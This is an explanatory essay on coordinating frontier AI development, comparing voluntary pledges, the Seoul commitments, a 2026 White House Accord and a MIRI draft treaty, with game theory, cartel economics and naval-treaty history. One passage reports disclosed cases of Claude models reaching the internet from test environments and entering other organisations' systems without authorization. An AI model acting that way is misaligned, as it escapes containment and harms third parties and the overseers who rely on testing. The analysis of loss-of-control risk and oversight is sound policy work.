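# International coordination on frontier AI between voluntary pledges and binding treaties

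## The range between a voluntary pledge and a binding treaty

International coordination on frontier AI is the effort by governments and AI companies to agree on how, and how fast, anyone builds the most capable AI systems. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A developer is a company or public body that trains such models. Developers need skilled staff, data and compute, which is the computing power used to train, study and run AI models. Engineers measure compute in chip-hours or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

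A pledge is a public promise that one party makes regardless of what others do, with no penalty for breaking it. A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a serious breach by one party can entitle the others to suspend their own obligations. Politically binding agreements fall between the two. Governments sign them and expect one another to keep them, but nobody can enforce them as international law. Companies cannot conclude treaties, and a developer's promise becomes law only if a government enacts it.

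People want more than a voluntary pledge because holding back alone puts a developer or a state at a disadvantage. A developer that delays a model for another three months of safety tests may lose customers, investors and staff to a rival that skipped them. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause on the rest of the world, another country might catch up in a couple of years. These are rough estimates from 2025, but even if the true numbers are twice as large, a state that pauses alone gives up its lead for a temporary delay.

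### Two games

Game theorists have two standard ways of writing this problem down, and a good deal of the disagreement about AI agreements is really disagreement about which one applies. Take two parties, A and B, which may be states or developers. Each either holds back or races. The numbers say how good each outcome is, for A first and then for B. In the prisoner's dilemma they look like this:

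| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is one point better either way, so A should race. The same reasoning applies to B, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Trust doesn't solve this, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back. Changing the payoffs would help, for example by adding a penalty for racing while the other side holds back. If a party that does this is caught half the time, the penalty has to be more than 2 points before holding back becomes the better choice.

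Now change a single number. Racing alone yields 2 where it used to yield 4:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which A now wants to do whatever B does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, so A should hold back if *p* is above one half. Restraint doesn't require punishment, but A needs to believe that B sees the same payoffs and to have some evidence that B is holding back. Even if A has no wish to race, it will do so if it sees only a 40% chance that B will hold back.

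The confidence *p* that A needs in order to hold back is 1/(4 − *T*), where *T* is the payoff from racing alone. At *T* = 2.5, that is two thirds. At *T* = 3, A gains nothing by holding back even with complete confidence, and above 3 the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

The reason usually given for a prize below 4 is that the winner may not control what it has built. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 if the new system stays under control and −6 if it does not. With a one-in-ten chance of losing control, the expected value is exactly 3, and any higher chance makes this an assurance game. If the catastrophe is scored at −96, which is hardly excessive if it means extinction, the threshold falls to one in a hundred. The catastrophe hits everyone, so the other payoffs from racing fall as well, but a party that faces a racer still does better by racing.

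Scher and colleagues favour the assurance game. They describe a race to superintelligence, AI far smarter than people at every cognitive task, as one that everybody loses, and they call the incentives to cheat on an agreement illusory. Their conclusion follows if they are right about the danger, but presidents and chief executives act on the payoffs they perceive. A government that thinks loss of control is far-fetched and a lead in AI is decisive in war is playing the first game, whether or not its beliefs are true. The MIRI researchers concede that, as of mid-2025, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. Their draft covers both cases, with inspections for parties that want reassurance and, as a last resort, force against parties that wrongly expect to benefit from winning.

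### What "binding" consists of

Agreements can be binding to different degrees and in different ways. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik, Slaughter and Snidal, 2000) distinguishes three properties, each of which is a matter of degree and can vary independently. Obligation is how far the parties are legally committed. Precision is how clearly the rules define what they require or forbid. Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party, such as a court or agency, to interpret and apply the rules and settle disputes. The paper rates the US–Soviet arms control treaties high on obligation and precision but low on delegation, since no third party had authority over the two superpowers.

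For AI, it helps to add three more dimensions. The first is monitoring, which is how anyone finds out whether a party keeps its word. It overlaps with delegation, but rivals can watch each other with satellites without delegating anything. The second is conditionality, which is whether a duty starts or lapses depending on what others do or what a model can do. The third is the consequences of breach, which can be as mild as embarrassment or more severe.

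Legal force is a poor guide to how much an agreement demands. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2005) distinguishes an agreement's legal form, its substance (how far the parties must depart from what they would have done anyway), and its structure for review and enforcement. Negotiators can trade these off against each other. For example, a state that fears being caught in breach of a binding agreement has a reason to weaken the terms before signing.

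A treaty can be legally binding and still require little. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted in 1985, did not require countries to cut production of any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added numerical limits two years later. The Basel Accord of 1988 was not a treaty, but in it central bankers from the Group of Ten countries agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. National regulators wrote this standard into their rules, including in many countries that had no part in the negotiations. The actions and numerical limits an AI agreement specifies are therefore a better first guide to its effects than its legal status.

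### Three texts

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments hosted a summit in Seoul and announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text is in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to define thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable, to say what it would do as a model approached them, and to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each also made a much stronger commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

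This promise is less demanding than it looks, because the company picks the threshold, measures its own model, and decides whether its safeguards suffice. It may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. A signatory could therefore weaken its framework every year and still comply with the letter of the commitments.

The governments in Seoul promised less than the companies did. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed their common dedication to cooperation and dialogue. China was not one of the ten, although the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai signed the companies' text. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* emphasized that the companies' signatories came from the US, China, the Middle East and Europe, and called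 this a world first.

Some signatories of the Seoul commitments produced their paperwork on time. Meta, for instance, published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, shortly before the French summit. The list of signatories also grew, according to the 7 February 2025 entry in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic has since disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents of their own. All three companies signed in Seoul, but an outsider can't easily tell whether any of them broke the commitments, because that depends on thresholds each company wrote for itself. The disclosures,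 at least, fit the Seoul promise of transparency.

At the first summit of the series, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers made a similar promise, agreeing to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. They may have done so later, but six months is a long delay when a new model can be released in less time.

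The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came on 29 September 2026, with one page of text and one of signatures. President Trump signed it together with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The first five had all been among the original sixteen in Seoul. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the wording. Each company is to have four layers of control:

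1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into systems unprompted
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
4. a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and sees that somebody fixes the problems

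The companies will also meet regularly to work on standards, and they acknowledge that turning the steps into law may make sense one day.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". According to the legal analysis in the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the Accord creates no legal duty, sets no penalty, puts no federal agency in charge, and leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

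US law may offer one way to enforce a voluntary pledge. According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, could punish a company that breaks a public promise. The case would be easy if a company announced an outside audit and never hired an auditor, but very hard if it promised "robust internal controls" that turned out to be mediocre.

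The third text is a full draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which no state has adopted. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility. States would have 120 days to register all of these and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. The researchers admit that the numbers are best guesses. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit compute.

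Here are the three texts against the six properties.

| | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House Accord (2026) | MIRI draft (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obligation** | Voluntary | Voluntary; "morally binding" to Trump | Legally binding on states, if any adopted it |
| **Precision** | Low: each company sets its own thresholds | Low on what is safe enough, higher on who must check | High: limits in FLOP and chip counts, deadlines in days |
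| **Delegation** | None | An auditor of the company's choosing; no public body | A technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |
| **Monitoring** | Companies' own public reports, minus sensitive matter | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Chip registers, inspectors, intelligence services, whistleblowers |
| **Conditionality** | On a model's risk, not on rivals' conduct | None | Chip clusters for parties only; exit on 12 months' notice |
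| **Consequences of breach** | None stated | None stated; perhaps the Federal Trade Commission | From extra monitoring and sanctions up to military action |

The first two columns both describe voluntary commitments, but they have different weaknesses. The Seoul text sets a point at which a company must stop, but only the company judges whether it has reached that point. The Accord adds an outside auditor but drops the stopping point. Its commitments include no slowdown, even though the companies' own leaders had earlier suggested that the pace of development should slow. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the text names no recipient outside the company. OpenAI could therefore keep every promise in the Accord while Anthropic learned little about whether OpenAI was holding back, which is what Anthropic needs to know in an assurance game.

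The MIRI draft is at the opposite end of the range on obligation and precision, but not on delegation. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus and must approve any inspection of a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection on its own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues borrowed the idea, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. States also enforce the agreement themselves. A state with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence may act alone, with sabotage or air strikes if other means have failed, and the council reviews the action afterwards. US–Soviet arms control followed the same pattern, with strict numerical limits and no independent arbiter. It may well be the only pattern that two great powers would accept,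 but it means that the draft relies mostly on enforcement powers the two countries already have.

### The parts of an arrangement in between

Many arrangements are possible between a voluntary pledge and a treaty that provides for air strikes. These arrangements have four parts, each of which changes the payoffs in the two games.

One part is a limit, which defines "holding back". Without it, the parties cannot agree on who is holding back. A limit can be as strict as a ban on training above a given number of FLOP or as mild as a delay before release.

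Another is a conditional commitment, which takes effect or lapses depending on what others do or what a model can do. Suppose a developer promises to hold back only as long as its rivals do. If they stop holding back, it gets the 0 in the table only until it finds out. It is then free to race too, which is bad, but less bad than being the only one to keep the promise.

Finding out requires a flow of information, such as reports from an outside evaluator working inside the company, or a channel for warning another government of an accident, like the one the United States and China announced in September 2026. Good news raises *p*, and bad news shortens the time that a party spends holding back alone.

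The last part is a response to breach, which is meant to reduce what a party gains by racing alone. Publicizing the breach is the easiest response. Stronger ones include cutting off access to chips, imposing sanctions, or the other side's return to racing.

None of the four requires a treaty, but they depend on one another. A condition is useless if nobody can observe whether it holds, and an inspector with no limit to check against can only describe what she saw. The order in which the parties adopt them also matters. In the staged path to a treaty that Scher and colleagues sketch, the United States and China begin with declarations and limited disclosures. They then add yearly confidential reports on their most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs, and negotiate hard limits only in the third stage. This order is sensible if the two countries are in an assurance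 game, because they lack knowledge of each other, but poor if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a party that learns its rival is holding back still does better by racing.

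## Why agreeing on capability differs from agreeing on prices or quotas

If two parties play a prisoner's dilemma only once, neither can punish the other for cheating. Companies that fix prices and countries that limit oil production deal with each other month after month, so the others may punish a member that cheats. Economists have worked out when such agreements last, and much of their theory applies to AI. The main problem is that a developer caught cheating may keep the capability it gained.

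### How a cartel holds together

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to keep prices high or output low. Suppose six sellers agree to charge $100 for something that costs $60 to make. Each would like to sell more at $95, as long as the other five stick to $100 and don't notice. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats this as a problem of information, because a member gains from breaking the agreement only until the others find out and match the lower price.

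Detection gets easier as cheating spreads. If rivals have a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount, they have a 63% chance of hearing about at least one of 100, and they are almost certain to hear about at least one of 1,000. Stigler concluded that cartels work better against many small buyers than against a few big ones. With big buyers, a seller mostly has to judge whether rivals are cheating from the customers it loses, and some would leave anyway. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) illustrates the problem with a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, but one who expects to lose 300 out of 1,000 and loses 400 should suspect the die.

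Stigler thought the best way to prevent secret discounts was to fix each cartel member's share of the market and inspect its output, since a discount is pointless if the seller can't sell more units. He made an exception where inspection is costly or ineffective, as it is with services. Where enforcement is weak, he expected members to ask less of each other by setting a price only slightly above the competitive one, so that cheating isn't very tempting.

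Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how to punish cheating when the evidence is noisy. In their model, each firm sees the market price but not what its rivals produce, and the price also moves with random swings in demand. The firms agree on a trigger price and restrict output while the market price stays above it. When the price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely, so restraint holds if the expected loss outweighs the gain.

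No firm in this model ever cheats, but price wars still break out because demand sometimes falls on its own. The firms know that nobody cheated, but they fight the price war anyway, because if they forgave every low price that looked innocent, overproducing would go unpunished and every firm would do it. *Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels* (Bernheim and Madsen, 2014) points out two facts about real cartels that standard models don't explain: members do cheat deliberately, and the others often let it pass even when they detect it.

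### OPEC's record

The best-known quota agreement is that of OPEC, the Organization of Petroleum Exporting Countries, which has assigned production quotas since 1982. *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Colgan, 2014) compared the quotas with monthly production estimates from the US government. From 1982 to 2009, OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96% of the time. Its nine principal members exceeded theirs by 10% on average, or 1.8 million barrels a day, which is more than Libya's entire output in 2009. The economist Smith put the average excess at only 4%, using ostensibly the same data for a different period.

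Changes in quotas explained at most 1.8% of the month-to-month changes in the nine members' production. Even if OPEC expects some cheating and sets its quotas low to allow for it, production should still rise and fall with the quotas. Colgan also found that OPEC members did not use up their reserves significantly more slowly than other producers, once he allowed for factors such as oil wealth per head and investment risk. Some economists, including Smith, still consider OPEC an imperfect cartel, and Colgan accepts that Saudi Arabia may have market power of its own.

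OPEC's record suggests that transparency alone will not make an AI agreement work. Oil production is easy to measure compared with almost anything in AI, and outsiders publish estimates every month. OPEC's members could see the overproduction and mostly tolerated it. OPEC also decides by consensus, so a country that cheats can veto any formal response.

### The condition for restraint

Five quantities determine whether a party does better by holding back than by cheating. Let *c* be its payoff in each period while both sides hold back, *d* its payoff in each period while it cheats undetected, and *p* its payoff in each period after the other side has found out and responded. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. The detection lag *L* is the number of periods a party can cheat before the response begins.

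Holding back forever is worth *c*/(1 − δ). Cheating brings *d* for *L* periods and *p* from then on, which is worth

[*d*(1 − δ^L) + *p*δ^L] / (1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good if *c* ≥ *d* − δ^L(*d* − *p*), which rearranges to

**δ^L ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *p*).**

Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, derive the same condition for firms that collude. The numerator of the fraction is the gain from cheating, and the denominator is how far the cheater's payoff falls once the other firms respond.

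The table gives the lowest δ at which restraint holds when *c* = 3 and *d* = 5. These values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the payoffs for AI.

| What the cheat gets after discovery | Lag of 1 period | Lag of 4 periods |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1: it loses its whole lead | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| *p* = 2: it keeps part of its lead | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| *p* = 3: it keeps more of its lead | No δ below 1 | No δ below 1 |

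At *p* = 3, the cheat is as well off after discovery as it would have been if it had complied, and it keeps the extra gains it made before discovery. Faster detection doesn't help, because the right-hand side of the condition is 1 however long detection takes. Only a lower *p* would help, for example by penalizing the cheat in addition to the other side's return to racing.

The lag may matter less than the table suggests if nobody is likely to win the race outright soon. With one-year periods, a government that discounts the future at roughly 5% a year has a δ of 0.95, and with *p* = 1 it would still hold back if detection took 13 years. But δ must also include the chance that a later round will happen, since cheating can't be punished without one. If the government sees a 30% chance each year that somebody wins outright, its δ falls to 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. The longest tolerable lag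 is then 1.7 years with *p* = 1 and one year with *p* = 2.

Detection may also be uncertain rather than slow. If the other side notices a breach either at once or not at all, the required δ with *p* = 1 rises from 0.50 to 0.67 when the chance of noticing is one in two, and to 0.91 when it is one in ten. Asking for less, as Stigler advises, lowers the required δ. At a lag of four periods, a milder limit with *c* = 2 and *d* = 2.5 needs a δ of only 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the stricter one. The milder limit still fails if the cheat gets 2 after discovery.

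Much depends on how long a lead gained by cheating lasts. Suppose the other side finds out after one period, and the cheater then gets 3 for *k* more periods before dropping to 1. The condition becomes δ + δ^(k+1) ≥ 1. For a lead that lasts 4 periods, δ must be at least about 0.75, and for one that lasts 12 periods, about 0.86. These values are demanding but possible, so an agreement can survive long-lived leads, though not permanent ones that are large enough.

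It is unclear whether an AI lead would fade or grow. Scher and colleagues guess that China would take six months to catch up with a paused United States, which suggests that leads fade. The opposing argument is recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build more capable models, then use those to build still more capable ones. The first developer to do this might see its lead grow after discovery, and *p* would then rise over time.

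### Five differences

Capability differs from a typical price or production quota in five ways, but some quotas share some of them.

| | Oil quota | Fishing quota | Limit on warships | Limit on AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard to observe?** | Hardly | Partly: crews can hide fish | Partly: the ship is visible, its weight less so | Yes |
| **Known only afterwards?** | No | Partly: nets bring up unwanted species | No: designers choose size and guns | Yes |
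| **Impossible to return?** | No: a producer can cut back | Yes, if the stock collapses | No: the owner can scrap the ship | Yes, once someone has copied the model |
| **Valued relative to rivals?** | A little | A little | Yes | Largely |
| **Breach endangers outsiders?** | No: buyers gain | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Capability has no standard unit, as oil has the barrel. A model's score depends on the test, the tools it may use and how much compute the tester lets it spend on each answer, and a developer can keep its best model in-house. These problems lengthen *L* and make detection less certain. Cartels in services have a similar problem, so the difference is one of degree.

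Unlike an oil ministry setting production at 2 million barrels a day, a developer cannot decide that a model will score exactly 70% on a biology test, so it can break a capability limit by accident. This brings back Green and Porter's dilemma, because if the other parties excuse honest accidents, a dishonest developer will claim to have had one. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman 1974) notes that regulators can hardly measure what seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but they can check whether the mine uses the required anti-pollution technology. The MIRI draft limits compute for a similar reason.

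An oil producer that returns to its quota gives up the extra income from then on. A trained model is a file, and a developer that promises to delete it can't easily prove that no copy remains. Its engineers will also remember how they built it. This pushes *p* up. An emptied fishery is just as hard to restore, but whoever overfished it loses future catch too, whereas a developer that cheats keeps a working model.

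Oil revenue buys the same things whatever the neighbours earn, but the value of a military capability depends on what rivals have. This can help or hurt an agreement, depending on the terms. If both sides cut back equally, neither falls behind, so each may lose little. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limits on his own navy could benefit Japan because the Americans would have to shrink theirs. But even a small secret advantage becomes more tempting, and the parties have to agree on a ratio. AI is only partly like this, because a model that helps doctors or programmers is useful even if a rival has a better one.

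When an oil cartel breaks down, motorists get cheaper petrol, and competition law forbids most private cartels because they hurt buyers. Breaching an agreement on dangerous AI puts people who never signed it at risk, as overfishing and pollution do. This also makes it harmful to punish cheating in the usual way, by abandoning restraint. Cartel members can fight a price war and then go back to restricting output from roughly where they left off, but a year of punitive racing would leave both sides with stronger models and put everyone else in more danger during that year. In Green and Porter's model, false alarms sometimes set off the punishment. A false alarm that lowers cement prices for a few months is tolerable, but one that starts a race to superintelligence is hard to accept.

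### Setting a price or setting a quantity

Even if nobody cheats, a regulator has to choose between capping an activity and charging for it. Weitzman asked which works better when the regulator doesn't know what compliance will cost. A cap fixes the quantity but leaves the cost uncertain. If the regulator sets a price instead, producers cut back more when doing so is cheap and less when it is expensive, which saves money but leaves the quantity uncertain.

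His formula for the advantage of the price over the quantity is

**Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).**

The quantity is something good, such as clean air or, for AI, restraint. σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit. C″ is how steeply the marginal cost rises as the quantity grows. B″ is how the benefit of one more unit changes as the quantity grows, and it is negative because each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Setting a price is better when Δ is positive, and setting a quantity is better when Δ is negative. With σ² = 4, C″ = 2 and B″ = −1, Δ is 0.5. If B″ is −6 instead, the value of extra units falls more sharply and Δ is −2.

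One of Weitzman's examples favours a price. If a country can buy and sell a good abroad at a fixed price, an extra unit is always worth that price, so B″ is zero. The planner should set the world price and let producers decide how much to make. In another example, a rescue operation needs a certain number of aircraft flights. The rescue fails with too few flights and gains nothing from extra ones. Ordering airlines to supply the flights is inefficient because costs differ between airlines, but it is better than offering a price that might not attract enough planes.

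Dangerous AI looks similar to the rescue operation. Suppose models below some level of capability do modest harm, while those above it can escape human control. The last bit of restraint needed to keep developers below that level is then worth far more than any further restraint. A cap seems the obvious choice, because a tax on training would not guarantee that every developer stays below the level, and a developer that expected to dominate the market would pay even a very high tax.

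The argument for a cap is weaker if nobody knows the level of capability at which harm jumps. If the regulator thinks this threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between two levels, each step through that range adds the same amount of expected harm. B″ is therefore zero there, and the formula favours a price. The case for a cap is stronger if the regulator thinks the threshold is probably near one level, but it then depends on how accurate that estimate is.

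A better argument for a cap comes from a footnote, and it works even if nobody knows the level of capability at which harm rises sharply. The formula assumes that surprises about costs are unrelated to surprises about benefits. Weitzman showed that if the two rise together, the case for a quantity limit gets stronger, because under a price producers cut back just when their output matters most. When B″ is zero, the cap is better as soon as the covariance between the two exceeds half of σ². In AI they probably do rise together. A discovery that makes models far more useful makes restraint more costly, and if it also makes them more dangerous, restraint becomes more valuable too. Under a tax, developers would respond to such a discovery by speeding up development.

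Weitzman derived his formula for choosing between prices and quantities for modest uncertainty around a known optimum, so it can't settle a question about extinction. He noted that a price can go disastrously wrong in more situations than a quantity can, which is a reason for caution. But his analysis of quantities assumes that the regulator can fix what it cares about, which here is capability. A regulator can cap compute, but better training methods will get more capability out of the same compute every year, so the cap loses some of the certainty that made it attractive.

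Weitzman's original rule for choosing between prices and quantities assumed a single authority. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) extends it to several jurisdictions that act strategically, and finds that each can still use the rule to choose between a price and a quantity. This requires their uncertainties to be independent, which is doubtful for AI because a published discovery reaches every country at once.

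### What shipbuilders did after 1922

Warships are the closest precedent in the table above, since their owners value them relative to rivals' ships and outsiders suffer if the agreement fails. On 6 February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited both the total size of parts of each fleet and the size and guns of each ship. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924) gives these limits:

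| Type of ship | Total tonnage | Limit on each ship |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital ships** (battleships and battlecruisers) | US and Britain 525,000 each; Japan 315,000; France and Italy 175,000 each | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns |
| **Aircraft carriers** | US and Britain 135,000 each; Japan 81,000; France and Italy 60,000 each | 27,000 tons, or 33,000 for two of them; 8-inch guns |
| **Other warships**, including cruisers | No limit | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns |

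The tonnage limits shifted construction from battleships to carriers. A U.S. Navy history explains that most of the battleship allowance was already used, while most of the carrier allowance was not. The treaty also let each country convert two existing capital-ship hulls into carriers, and the United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. The negotiators wanted to restrain battleships, the most powerful weapon of 1922, but they also helped build up the carriers that would replace them.

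The limits on individual ships became targets. Before the treaty, few cruisers had come close to its limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Afterwards all five navies built cruisers up to those limits, because a smaller one would have been outgunned. They could build as many as they could afford, because the treaty set no total for cruisers. Designers tried to fit more speed, armour and firepower into the permitted weight, and some ships exceeded it. Japan's *Myōkō* class came out well above 10,000 tons, but a foreign observer could hardly have told by looking.

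Builders also designed ships just below the thresholds. The treaty's definition of an aircraft carrier left out ships of 10,000 tons or less, so Japan designed a small carrier, the *Ryūjō*, to stay outside its carrier total. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the rules to such carriers and set totals for British, American and Japanese cruisers (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Closing these gaps took eight years. That delay was tolerable when a large warship took several years to build, but AI developers release new models every few months.

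The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors. Each country had to tell the others when it began and finished a replacement capital ship or carrier, and how large the ship would be. Countries had eighteen months to take surplus ships out of service, and could sink them, break them up or keep one at a time as a target. Foreign governments could see that a battleship was gone, which is not possible with a deleted model. The treaty's rules for existing ships are a closer parallel to AI, because owners could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack to an old battleship, much as a developer can go on improving a model after its main training run.

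The limits on total fleet size were dropped first. They held Japan's battleship fleet to three fifths of the American or British one, and by the mid-1930s Japan would no longer accept that. A new treaty in 1936 still limited each capital ship to 35,000 tons, but it set no fleet totals, and Japan didn't sign it. A cap on each country's total AI compute would start the same dispute over ratios. Limiting the compute of each training run instead would treat everyone alike, but developers could train any number of models just below the limit.

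## Three things a limit can be set on: capability, compute and waiting time

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing the frontier". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, take this to mean moderating when anyone in a given jurisdiction develops AI above a specified capability level. Under pacing, development continues, but each level of capability arrives later than it otherwise would.

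A pacing rule has to apply to something people can measure, and the proposals of November 2026 differ on what that should be. OpenAI wants to limit how capable models become. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project want to limit the compute companies use to improve them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a delay before a new model may help build the next one. The proposals mostly concern American companies, but an international agreement could use the same limits.

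### Capability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. OpenAI argues that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding. It also wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the limits a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

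The most important detail is how to measure "smart". OpenAI suggests perplexity, used alongside other tests. A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To measure perplexity, a developer runs the model on text that was kept out of its training and records the probability it gave to each token that did come next. If there are *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

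**log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)/*N*.**

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

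In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gives approximate values for several models.

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|
| **0.99** (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation |
| **0.91** (GPT-4) | Reason productively in written steps |
| **0.76** (a 2026 model) | Solve open problems in mathematics |
| **0.68–0.70** (expected next) | Unknown |

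If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose only from 37% to 47% between the original ChatGPT and models that can produce new mathematics. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as finding a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named neither the limit nor a date.

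Perplexity has three advantages as a basis for a limit. It measures the result of training, so a developer can't get around the limit by finding a better algorithm, as it could with a cap on FLOP. A developer can also watch perplexity fall during training and stop in time, whereas it may discover that a model can hack only when it tests the finished model. Finally, perplexity doesn't max out as quickly as ordinary tests do. By the time of GPT-4, models had largely mastered the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

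Two companies' scores are hard to compare because the companies train on different data and test on different text. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal codebase, which its rivals presumably can't use. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* adds that a comparison requires splitting text into tokens the same way. Suppose two companies' models assign the same probability to a document, and its negative logarithm is 900. If one company splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would still need a shared test text that neither had trained on.

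A more serious weakness is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Developers then train the model further, for example to reason step by step, which Pachocki says makes it drastically more capable without lowering its perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, which was larger, scored better than either. A limit set just below GPT-5.2's score would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.2, the much more capable model.

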